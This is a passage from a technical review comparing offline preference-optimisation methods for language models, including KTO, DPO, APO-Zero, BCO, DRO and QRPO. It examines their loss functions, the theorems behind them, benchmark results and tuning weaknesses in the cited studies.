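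A third experiment used Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. According to GPT-4, the DPO model beat the reference answers 60.0% of the time and the KTO model 65.2%. When KTO was trained on only one response per prompt, which meant 72% less data, it won 63.1% of the time. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost four points either way and overlap, so GPT-4's verdicts alone don't establish that KTO was better. In 214 comparisons for each model, human judges preferred KTO's answer to the reference 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a larger and statistically significant gap. The human judgments are better evidence for KTO than the GPT-4 scores, since GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons.

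To check whether KTO needed both responses from each pair, the team discarded up to 90% of the good responses before training Llama 7B. They gave each remaining good response about 13 times the weight of a bad one. The model still did at least as well as one trained with DPO on the full dataset. Matching DPO was a fairly low standard, however, because in the team's tests preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

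The simplified PPO with rewards of +1 and −1, which had matched DPO on all but the largest model, also learned from split pairs. It limited each token's probability to between a quarter and four times its value under the reference model, and its results depended heavily on its settings.

### Split pairs are not ordinary thumbs-ups

The labels in all these experiments came from comparisons. Even when the researchers kept only one response per prompt, its label still depended on whether it was preferred to the other response. Splitting pairs also gives every prompt one good label and one bad one, and keeping one response from each pair at random leaves a hard prompt as likely as an easy one to have a good label. Real users probably approve of most answers to easy questions and reject most answers to hard ones, so their labels depend on the prompt as well as the response. The experiments show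 that KTO can learn without both responses to a prompt, but they don't test it on the customer records and button presses that its creators had in mind.

The settings raise another doubt. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran every method at DPO's default learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. This probably hurt KTO's results, because they found that KTO works best at two to ten times DPO's best rate. But they also used a standard setting of $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, which later work suggests was far from the best value.

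In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used a very similar recipe, fine-tuning Mistral 7B on example conversations and then training it on UltraFeedback. They tried six values of $\beta$ for DPO, including 0.1, and the best was 0.005. DPO raised their model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.6% to more than 18%. In the 2024 KTO experiment, DPO raised it only from 6.4% to 7.8%, and KTO reached 12.5%. The two teams' evaluations may differ in detail, but the size of the gap suggests that the KTO experiment compared two poorly tuned methods.

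### Eight losses tuned alike

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested which differences between direct methods affect the results. They trained models with eight losses on the same preference pairs, after the same supervised fine-tuning. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and usually several learning rates, using about 651 GPU-days in total.

Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The researchers classify the other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) as pointwise because they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's regardless of the gap. This classification is slightly loose, since Cal-DPO combines a DPO-like term with a fixed target for each response's score.

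The first two columns of results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. The last column is for Llama 3.2 3B, which summarised Reddit posts. All results are win rates in per cent, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Loss | Type | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 26.8 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 28.2 | 91.4 |
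| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 27.7 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 28.3 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 23.2 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 23.2 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 23.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 20.8 | 87.2 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks, on both the 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to assign eight methods to two groups of four, and the actual split into pairwise and pointwise losses produced the largest gap between groups. That gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. The test treats the eight losses as unrelated, although several are closely related, so the evidence is a little weaker than the p-value implies.

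On summaries, the easiest task, seven of the eight losses were within about two points of each other, and APO-Zero came first. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, pairwise losses had a significant advantage on two of four measures. Their advantage on a third fell just short of significance, and the fourth showed practically no difference.

The team also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, where a program could check the answers without an AI judge. At 7 billion parameters, the two types of loss performed about equally well. At 14 billion, the pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% across six benchmarks and the pointwise losses 30.8% to 31.0%. On GSM8K, DPO and APO-Zero both scored 87%. With careful tuning, neither had a lead close to KTO's 13.5 points on that benchmark, though the models and training data were different.

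The cleanest test kept the scoring formula fixed and changed only whether the loss used the gap between two responses' scores or treated each response separately. Across two further scoring formulas and two model sizes, the pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. An unrelated feature of DPO or SimPO is therefore less likely to explain the main result.

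### APO-Zero as a stand-in for KTO

KTO was not among the eight losses, but APO-Zero is almost the same thing. APO-Zero belongs to the Anchored Preference Optimization family, and its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta h_w\big) + \sigma\big(\beta h_l\big)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Now split the pair into a good and a bad example, set both of KTO's weights to 1, fix its reference point $z_0$ at zero, and add the two losses. Since $1-\sigma(-u) = \sigma(u)$,

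$$\big[1-\sigma(\beta h_w)\big] + \big[1-\sigma(-\beta h_l)\big] = 1 - \sigma(\beta h_w) + \sigma(\beta h_l) = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}}$$

The extra 1 is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore did test KTO on balanced data, but without its reference point.

In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, removing the reference point hurt KTO on reasoning benchmarks but lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by only 0.4 points, from 12.5% to 12.1%. In the later study, APO-Zero, which lacks the reference point, trailed DPO by 3.7 points on the length-corrected version of that benchmark. If the effect is similar in other models, restoring the reference point wouldn't close that gap.

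However, APO-Zero did best on the Llama and Mistral models at the lowest learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have improved it. Likewise, DPO did best on the 8-billion-parameter model at the highest rate they tried, and might have improved with a higher one. The confidence intervals of APO-Zero and DPO also overlap on ArenaHard. The evidence that KTO gains less from pairs than DPO does is therefore indirect, but it comes from a much better-tuned comparison than the 2024 evidence for the opposite conclusion.

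### Why splitting a pair might cost something

Gorbatovski and colleagues think the explanation is how the two kinds of loss affect a prompt's scores as a whole. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the implied rewards are 6 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, so the order is already right. DPO pushes the two scores apart with a force of about 0.12 in each direction. APO-Zero pushes the chosen response up with a force of only 0.002 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.018, which lowers the prompt's scores on balance, because it treats a rejected response with a score well above zero as a mistake.

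A pairwise loss generally has the form $\phi(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the two responses. Its derivatives with respect to the scores are $\phi'$ and $-\phi'$, which sum to zero, so the loss has no gradient that shifts all of a prompt's scores together. A pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$, and its two derivatives cancel only by coincidence, so it can shift the scores together. KTO's reference point doesn't prevent this in practice, because every prompt in the batch shares one estimate of $z_0$.

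The hypothesis is that learning these shifts uses up some of the model's limited capacity, which it could otherwise use to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. The model has capacity to spare on an easy task, and it makes little progress with either kind of loss on a task that is far too hard. The two losses should therefore give different results only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

To test this, the researchers built a small version of the problem. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1, and each response had a numerical quality. For prompts below 0.5, they added a bonus of 0.9 to the quality of both responses. A small neural network took the prompt and the quality as input and was trained to score the better response higher. With a pairwise loss, it could succeed by giving higher quality a higher score. With a pointwise loss, it also had to learn which prompts carried the bonus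 and subtract it, because a rejected response with the bonus could have a higher quality than a chosen one without it.

The results fitted the hypothesis. Networks with three hidden units were more accurate with pairwise losses, while the difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four. When the researchers removed the bonus, all the losses did equally well. The hypothesis is less well supported for language models. Gorbatovski and colleagues matched each language task to a network size after seeing the results, and they didn't separately measure how hard the tasks were. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training, as the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't show that removing the variation made the responses worse.

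The miniature experiment also suggests that the drawback comes from how researchers make the labels. When both responses to a prompt have the bonus, splitting the pair labels one of them bad, even though both may be good by any fixed standard. A person who judged each response separately might approve of both, and those labels would not train the network to subtract the bonus. Labels that people give directly could therefore avoid this drawback, but they introduce another, because people's standards differ.

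Ignoring shifts has a downside too. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out that a pairwise loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. They keep a pairwise term but add one that directly raises the chosen response's probability and another that stops tokens in the rejected response from becoming too unlikely. They report better results than DPO and SimPO on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. However, they ran DPO at only one setting, again $\beta = 0.1$, so the comparison has the same weakness as KTO's.

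### Can binary labels recover the order that pairs give?

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method that trains the policy to classify responses as good or bad, comes with an argument that binary labels lose nothing essential. Song summarises the result as showing that they are enough to recover the same ordering of responses as DPO. An inequality explains why this is plausible. Write $a$ for $\beta h_w$ and $b$ for $\beta h_l$. Then

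$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}+e^{b}+e^{b-a}} \;<\; \frac{1}{1+e^{b-a}} = \sigma(a-b)$$

and taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b)$$

The left side is the DPO loss on a pair, and the right side is the loss of a classifier that classifies the two responses separately. If training makes the classifier's loss very small, the DPO loss must also be small, and the chosen response must score higher than the rejected one.

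But the inequality guarantees little unless the classifier's loss is close to zero, which rarely happens in real training. For the scores of 6 and 4, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 4.02, almost all of it because the rejected response scores above zero. Two of the losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, ORPO and ASFT, are related in the same way. Both use the odds that the model produces a response, but ORPO compares the odds for the two responses, whereas ASFT classifies each response separately. ASFT's loss is always at least as large as ORPO's, so in theory lowering one should lower the other. Yet ORPO scored 20.9% on ArenaHard and ASFT 13.5%. BCO was not in the study and may do better than ASFT, but the inequality alone doesn't guarantee it.

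When the data were never paired, the argument also assumes that the good and bad labels come from similar prompts. The inequality compares a good and a bad response to the same prompt, but under this assumption it can still hold on average with one response per prompt. If users mostly praise recipes and mostly complain about tax advice, there are few bad recipes and little good tax advice to compare.

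### What KTO's theorems assume

Ethayarajh and colleagues offered two theorems to help explain why KTO could outperform DPO on the same data. One is the result that, when people disagree about two responses, A and B, KTO's best policy sides with the majority while DPO's may not. The proof shows where the difference comes from. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

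$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Suppose that 60% prefer A to B, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model makes B three times as likely as A. The ratio of A to B under DPO's policy is then 1.5 divided by 3, or one half, so the policy produces B two-thirds of the time. This is the intended compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model under the RLHF objective, and a smaller $\beta$ would shift the policy towards A.

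With equal weights of 1, KTO's loss on the same data comes to

$$1 - (2p-1)\big[\sigma(u_A) - \sigma(u_B)\big]$$

where $u$ is $\beta$ times a response's distance from the reference point. With that point fixed, this always falls as A becomes likelier and B less likely, so the best policy gives A every time, whatever the reference model preferred. That is an advantage if the minority made mistakes and the reference model is poor. If people simply have different tastes, or the reference model has good reasons to avoid A, it isn't.

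The theorem also requires equal weights. With the 4:3 ratio that worked best on human feedback, KTO's loss also falls when B becomes more likely, unless more than 57% of people prefer A. The theorem describes a policy after unlimited training on repeated judgements of the same two responses, but most preference datasets contain a single judgement of each pair. The theorem therefore can't explain much of what happened in one pass through UltraFeedback.

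According to the other theorem, fitting people's preferences perfectly doesn't determine how much they value the responses. Raising every reward for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the preferences or the best policy, but it does change the values that a curved function such as $\sigma$ assigns. Two responses with rewards 1 and 0 above the reference point have values of 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards changes the values to 0.98 and 0.95. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that this helps explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger when humans judged the responses than when GPT-4 did.

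The proof raises the rewards but keeps the reference point fixed. In KTO's own definition, the reference point is an average over the responses to the same prompt, so it would also rise by 3, and the values would stay the same. The theorem applies only if something else fixes the reference point, as KTO's shared estimate partly does. Even then, the policy is identical in both cases, so users would receive the same responses. The human judges in the OpenAssistant experiment only chose between two answers, so their choices couldn't reflect a change that affects both answers equally. The theorem is a fair point about what comparisons can reveal, but not a reason to expect better responses from KTO.

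### Image generators and diffusion language models

Researchers have also applied KTO to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. Computing the exact probability of a finished image is impractical, because the model could have reached it by many routes. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) therefore applied the KTO loss to individual steps, a method called Diffusion-KTO, and used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

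Li and colleagues also took their labels from pairs, but by a more generous rule than KTO's. They counted an image as good if anyone had ever preferred it to another, which gave about 238,000 good images and 691,000 bad ones. In a study with 300 human responses, people preferred their model's images to those of a DPO-trained version 69% of the time. Its win rate under automatic scorers ranged from 51.6% to 78.4%. But the DPO version was a model its developers had already released, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

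Some language models work by diffusion, filling in masked words over several rounds. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapted KTO to one of these, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, by replacing each response's probability with a lower bound that is easier to estimate. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. For LLaDA-1.5, which its developers had trained on about 350,000 pairs, the figures were 57.2% and 60.3%. The researchers say this comparison is not like for like, because the training data differed in amount and kind. Their single labels also came from splitting pairs.

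Jindal and colleagues found that discarding good examples hurt much more than discarding bad ones, even after they adjusted the weights. This is a reason not to rely too much on the earlier result that KTO can do without 90% of its good examples.

### Choosing a method with and without pairs

A developer who already has pairs should probably keep them together and put some effort into tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommended DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise. They gave UltraFeedback as an example of data noisy enough to call for KTO, but tuned pairwise losses later did better on that dataset. The question is still open, mainly because KTO did well with human judges on OpenAssistant, while the later study used AI-labelled data and AI judges for its chat experiments.

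DPO requires pairs, so its advantage on paired data matters only if a developer can collect them. For a developer who can't, single labels are worth using if they improve the existing model. KTO with one response per prompt raised Zephyr's GSM8K score from 39.0 to 50.0 and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 6.4% to 11.6%. Labels from real users may help less or more, because they lack the balance of good and bad labels that splitting pairs provides.

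To compare the two kinds of feedback directly, researchers would give similar groups of people the same amount of time, ask one group to compare responses and the other to judge them one at a time, and train a model on each set of answers with a well-tuned method. None of these experiments did that. Splitting a pair turns one human judgement into two training labels, whereas users would have to make two separate judgements to provide two labels. The experiments therefore can't show how many thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs it would take to replace a thousand comparisons.

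## Can numerical scores be used directly?

Online reinforcement learning has always used scores directly, as in the last stage of RLHF. Pairs of responses became necessary only with DPO and similar offline methods.

### Scores in online training

A raw score doesn't show whether a response should become more likely, because 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Online algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the score. In PPO, the baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts how well the policy will do on each prompt. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy.

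Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. As Song explains, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt from the current policy and uses their mean score as the baseline. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, give the formula for the result, which is known as the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy writes four programs and only the first passes its tests, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first program has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero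 and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. GRPO takes one score per response, but it learns only from differences within a group.

Both algorithms need new responses throughout training and a way to score them immediately. A developer who has only old responses and their ratings can't supply these. The developer could fit a reward model to the ratings and then run reinforcement learning, but direct methods were meant to replace that pipeline.

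### Four ways to use a score offline

Suppose people have scored two notes to a landlord 9 and 6 out of ten, and two poems 4 and 1. An offline method can use these scores in four ways:

| Approach | Example | Notes (9 and 6) | Poems (4 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold of 5 | KTO | Good, good | Bad, bad |
| Make a pair | DPO | First is better | First is better |
| Fit the difference | REBEL | Gap of 3 | Gap of 3 |
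| Fit each score | DRO, QRPO | Each score, adjusted for the prompt | Each score, adjusted for the prompt |

The threshold discards the difference between the two notes and trains the policy to avoid both poems, even if the better one is as good as the model can manage. A separate threshold for each prompt would help, but the developer would need to know the typical score for that prompt.

A developer who has more than two scored responses to a prompt can train on the whole ranking instead of making pairs. Haldar and colleagues had a reward model score five responses to each prompt, sorted them, and trained models on either pairs or full rankings for the same number of steps. They checked whether the trained policy's probabilities put the responses in the right order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters,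 the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.10 after DPO, 0.11 after a ranked version of DPO, and 0.15 after training with a ranked loss related to KTO's. Both ranked methods did better than DPO, but all the correlations are low, and this comparison did not measure whether models trained on rankings wrote better answers than those trained on pairs.

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the size of the gap between two scores. In the form described by Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, its loss is

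$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)] - [r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In REBEL, the partition function cancels as it does in DPO. With $\beta = 1$, if the first response scores 3 points higher than the second, the policy is trained to raise the odds of the first against the second by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. If it scores 8 points higher, the factor is about 3,000, whereas DPO would treat the two cases alike. But REBEL still needs two scored responses to the same prompt.

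To train on one scored response, a method has to fit

$$\beta\,h_\theta(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. Sampling doesn't solve this. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much. Rare, very good responses therefore dominate the average, and a small sample will miss them. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at this $\beta$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt.

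Solving the problem wouldn't teach the policy that the notes were better than the poems, because raising every score for a prompt by the same amount still doesn't change the best policy. The benefit of fitting single scores is that a developer can use prompts that have only one response.

### DRO learns the missing term

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to predict the term that sampling can't estimate. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, call this network's output $V(x)$, and it should end up equal to $\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy and the second network minimise the same squared error:

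$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At the start of training, every implied reward $h_\theta$ is zero, so a response becomes more likely if its score is above $V(x)$ and less likely if it is below. This change stops when the implied reward matches the adjusted score. A thumbs-up can be treated as a score of 1 and used in the same loss.

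Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the correct $V(x)$ minimise this loss. They also prove that no other combination does, as long as the data can include every response that the reference model could give. The correct combination makes the loss zero. For any other combination to do so, every response would have to satisfy

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{V(x)/\beta}}$$

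The probabilities must sum to one, which is true for only one value of $V(x)$, and that value determines the policy. A developer can therefore train the two networks side by side without enforcing consistency between them, and in theory they will reach the correct solution.

Real data don't meet the condition. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$, the correct $V$ is 0.55 and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.78. If the dataset contains only A, with its reward of 1, the loss is also zero when $V = 1$ and A's probability stays at 0.5, or when $V = 0.4$ and A's probability is 0.91. One response isn't enough to determine which value is right, so the second network has to estimate $V$ from similar prompts, and the theorem doesn't cover how accurate that estimate will be.

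Mistakes in $V(x)$ matter more here than mistakes in the baseline of an online algorithm. When the policy trains on its own samples, the effects of a poor baseline average out, so the only harm is noisier updates. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this averaging, so mistakes in $V(x)$ make the final policy wrong. Richemond and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the error in $V(x)$ and shrinks as $\beta$ rises.

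This is also the basis of their criticism of KTO, which uses one reference point for every prompt in a batch. In their analysis, a shared reference point gives the optimal policy if the correct value is the same for all prompts, which is unlikely when some prompts are much harder than others. When they tested this within DRO, the trained model beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons with a separate value for each prompt, and in 72.1% with one value per batch. This supports the criticism, although KTO uses a different loss and may suffer more or less from sharing a reference point.

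### How DRO compared with KTO

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, and had Google's PaLM 2 judge the answers.

| Comparison | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRO beats the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beats the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO beats KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO clearly outperformed KTO in these tests, but DRO used the scores directly. KTO needs labels, so the researchers labeled a response good if its score was above the average for its batch. A decent answer to a hard prompt could be labeled bad because the other prompts in the batch were easy. Part of DRO's lead may therefore come from this crude threshold. A fairer test would have given KTO a threshold for each prompt, or given both methods the same binary labels.

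The tuning also leaves some doubt. KTO did best at $\beta = 5$, the highest of the three values tested, so a higher value might have been better still. DRO's lead was smaller on the larger model, and both models are small by current standards.

DRO's main practical drawback is that it needs a second network. Using one network for both jobs saved memory, but the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%.

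### Estimating the term from other scored responses

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, drop the second network. They use datasets with several scored responses per prompt and estimate the partition function from those:

$$\hat Z(x) = \sum_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}$$

The rest of the method is DRO's squared error, up to a scaling factor. But the true $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could give, and the method's estimate covers only the few in the dataset, so it is far too small. The target probability of each response is its term in the sum divided by the total, so the targets for those few responses add up to one. A policy that fully minimized the loss would produce only those responses. If a prompt has a single response, the score cancels out and the target probability is one, however bad the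 response was. A real model won't reach these targets, but they make the method closer to imitation than its derivation suggests.

Faye and colleagues nevertheless report that it beat KTO and DRO on six models with up to 8 billion parameters. On prompts from UltraFeedback, GPT-4o preferred its answers to KTO's between 83% and 93% of the time. On AlpacaEval, which the models had not trained on, the range was 56% to 63%.

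KTO seems to have been a weak comparison in this study. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the new method beat KTO slightly more often than it beat the supervised fine-tuning baseline on all six models, which suggests that KTO had made the models worse. All the methods ran with $\beta = 1$, while KTO's creators recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for larger fine-tuned models. The new method depends on having several responses per prompt. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the responses, Mistral 7B's win rate against the fine-tuning baseline fell from 88.6% to 85.1%.

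### QRPO replaces the score with a rank

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the scores so that $Z(x)$ becomes a known number. Matrenok and colleagues start from the fact that $Z(x)$ depends on the responses only through their scores. Two prompts with completely different responses but the same distribution of scores have the same $Z(x)$. So a developer who knew the distribution of the reference model's scores could calculate $Z(x)$ from it, without summing over all responses.

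For real scores, nobody knows the distribution. QRPO therefore replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big]$$

A quantile of 0.9 means that the response does at least as well as 90% of what the reference model would write for that prompt. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, since a tenth of the responses fall in the top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on. The partition function is then the average of $e^{t/\beta}$ over that interval:

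$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

It is the same for every prompt, so the loss needs neither a second response nor a second network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203. The target for each response is to become $e^{q/\beta}/Z$ times as likely as it was under the reference model:

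| Quantile | Target likelihood, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 times |
| 0.77 | Unchanged |
| 0.9 | 3.7 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times |

At $\beta = 0.1$, an average response becomes much less likely, and only the top 23% of responses become more likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, only about the top 5% do. No response can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely, however high its score. The result is similar to sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses from the reference model and keeping the best one, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means the best of 11.

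However, QRPO optimises a score's quantile rather than the original score. If the reference model's answers score between 7.0 and 7.2, a tiny improvement can move a response from the middle of the ranking to the top. If one answer is brilliant and the next best is mediocre, their quantiles may be almost equal. Like grading on a curve, using quantiles discards much of what a numerical score adds to an ordering. Matrenok and colleagues show that a developer can apply a further function to the quantile to reshape the rewards and still calculate $Z$, but they leave the choice of function largely to future work.

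### How well QRPO works

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method across different datasets and settings. They scored the chat responses with a reward model, ArmoRM, and turned the scores into pairs for DPO and SimPO, so all four methods used the same judgements. For the programming task, they scored each solution to a LeetCode problem by the share of tests it passed. The chat results below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is the average share of tests passed, all in per cent.

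| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column. Its lead over the next best method was usually small, and on LeetCode it was 2.5 points, with error bars of 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. The researchers argue that programming suits QRPO because a test pass rate is already a score, and converting it into pairs loses information. REBEL's result counts against that explanation. REBEL uses the exact difference between two pass rates, yet it scored four points lower than DPO, which uses only the order of the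 two solutions. On chat, REBEL never beat DPO by more than 0.1 points. Using the size of the difference didn't help in these experiments, so QRPO's advantage probably comes from something else.

QRPO's quantile estimates also relied on comparisons. The researchers sampled responses from the reference model and estimated the quantile as the fraction that scored no higher than the training response. On Magpie-Air they sampled only one response per prompt, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the training response scored at least as well as the sample. QRPO's results on that dataset therefore came from a binary label for each training response, produced by a comparison. On UltraFeedback they used three samples per prompt, which allows four possible values.

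A better argument for QRPO is that it gives each response its own target. DPO pushes the two responses in a pair apart even if both are better than anything the policy would write, and may make one or both less likely. In one dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$, QRPO's targets make responses above a quantile of 0.77 more likely and those below it less likely, and training moved the preferred and rejected responses in the intended directions. But the best chat results came at $\beta = 0.0003$, where almost every training response becomes less likely, and the policy improves only if the lost probability happens to go to better responses. Matrenok and colleagues saw models trained with small values of $\beta$ improve quickly and then get sharply worse, and they advise against such values for training a model on many tasks.

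The researchers also report less length bias. They took the best Llama model from each method on Magpie-Air and checked whether the answers that training had made more likely tended to be longer. This was true for DPO and SimPO, but not for QRPO and REBEL. ArmoRM's developers trained it not to favour long answers, and the researchers suggest that converting its scores into pairs loses this correction. That may explain the result for REBEL, which was trained on the actual scores, but QRPO was trained only on zeros and ones in that experiment. QRPO may also still produce long answers. On UltraFeedback, its Llama model won 65.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length and 49.8% after it, which suggests that long answers were winning many of them.

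The study did not include KTO, DRO or any online method, so it can't show whether QRPO is the best way to learn from single scores.

### Extra samples and coarse scores

QRPO needs the reference model to write extra responses before training starts, and each one needs a score. The experiments used between 1 and 20 per prompt. One to three were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, because most of those responses beat the reference model's. When the training responses came from the reference model, more samples steadily improved the results. With ten samples, the estimate for a response whose true quantile is 0.9 is typically off by about 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of that size is enough to make the target likelihood more than double or less than half what it should be.

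Quantiles also become less useful as the policy improves. Once nearly all its responses beat the reference model's, their quantiles are all close to 1. Developers can fix this by making the improved policy the new reference model, but they then have to sample and score responses again.

Coarse scores cause a different problem, because ties stop the quantiles from being evenly spread. Suppose a program marks answers as pass or fail, and 20% of the reference model's answers pass. A pass has a quantile of 1, and a failure has a quantile of 0.8, since it does no worse than the other failures. At $\beta = 0.1$, the standard formula would make failures 1.35 times as likely as before, which is plainly wrong. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate how often each value occurs and calculate $Z$ for each prompt:

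$$Z(x) \approx \sum_i \hat p_i\, e^{q_i/\beta}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the share of reference responses with the $i$-th score, and $q_i$ is that score's quantile. In the example, $Z$ rises to about 6,790. The target is now to make passes 3.2 times as likely and failures 0.44 times as likely, which would raise the pass rate from 20% to 65%.

The corrected formula still raises the likelihood of rare successes only slightly. If only 1% of the reference model's answers pass, a failure has a quantile of 0.99, and the target for a pass is just 1.1 times its original likelihood. Unless the developer reshaped the quantiles, the policy would learn least from the problems where a correct answer is most valuable. Matrenok and colleagues include the coarse version for completeness but don't test it in their experiments.

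The need to score extra responses limits which scores QRPO can use. A reward model or a test suite can score as many as the developer likes. But if a tenant rated a note four out of five, that rating has no quantile until someone, ideally the same tenant, rates other notes for the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues motivate QRPO partly by pointing out that ratings are easier to collect from people than preferences, yet their method can't use a lone human rating without a model to predict the others. DRO can use a lone rating directly, provided its second network can estimate the typical rating for that prompt.

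## Can a model learn from praise alone or complaints alone?

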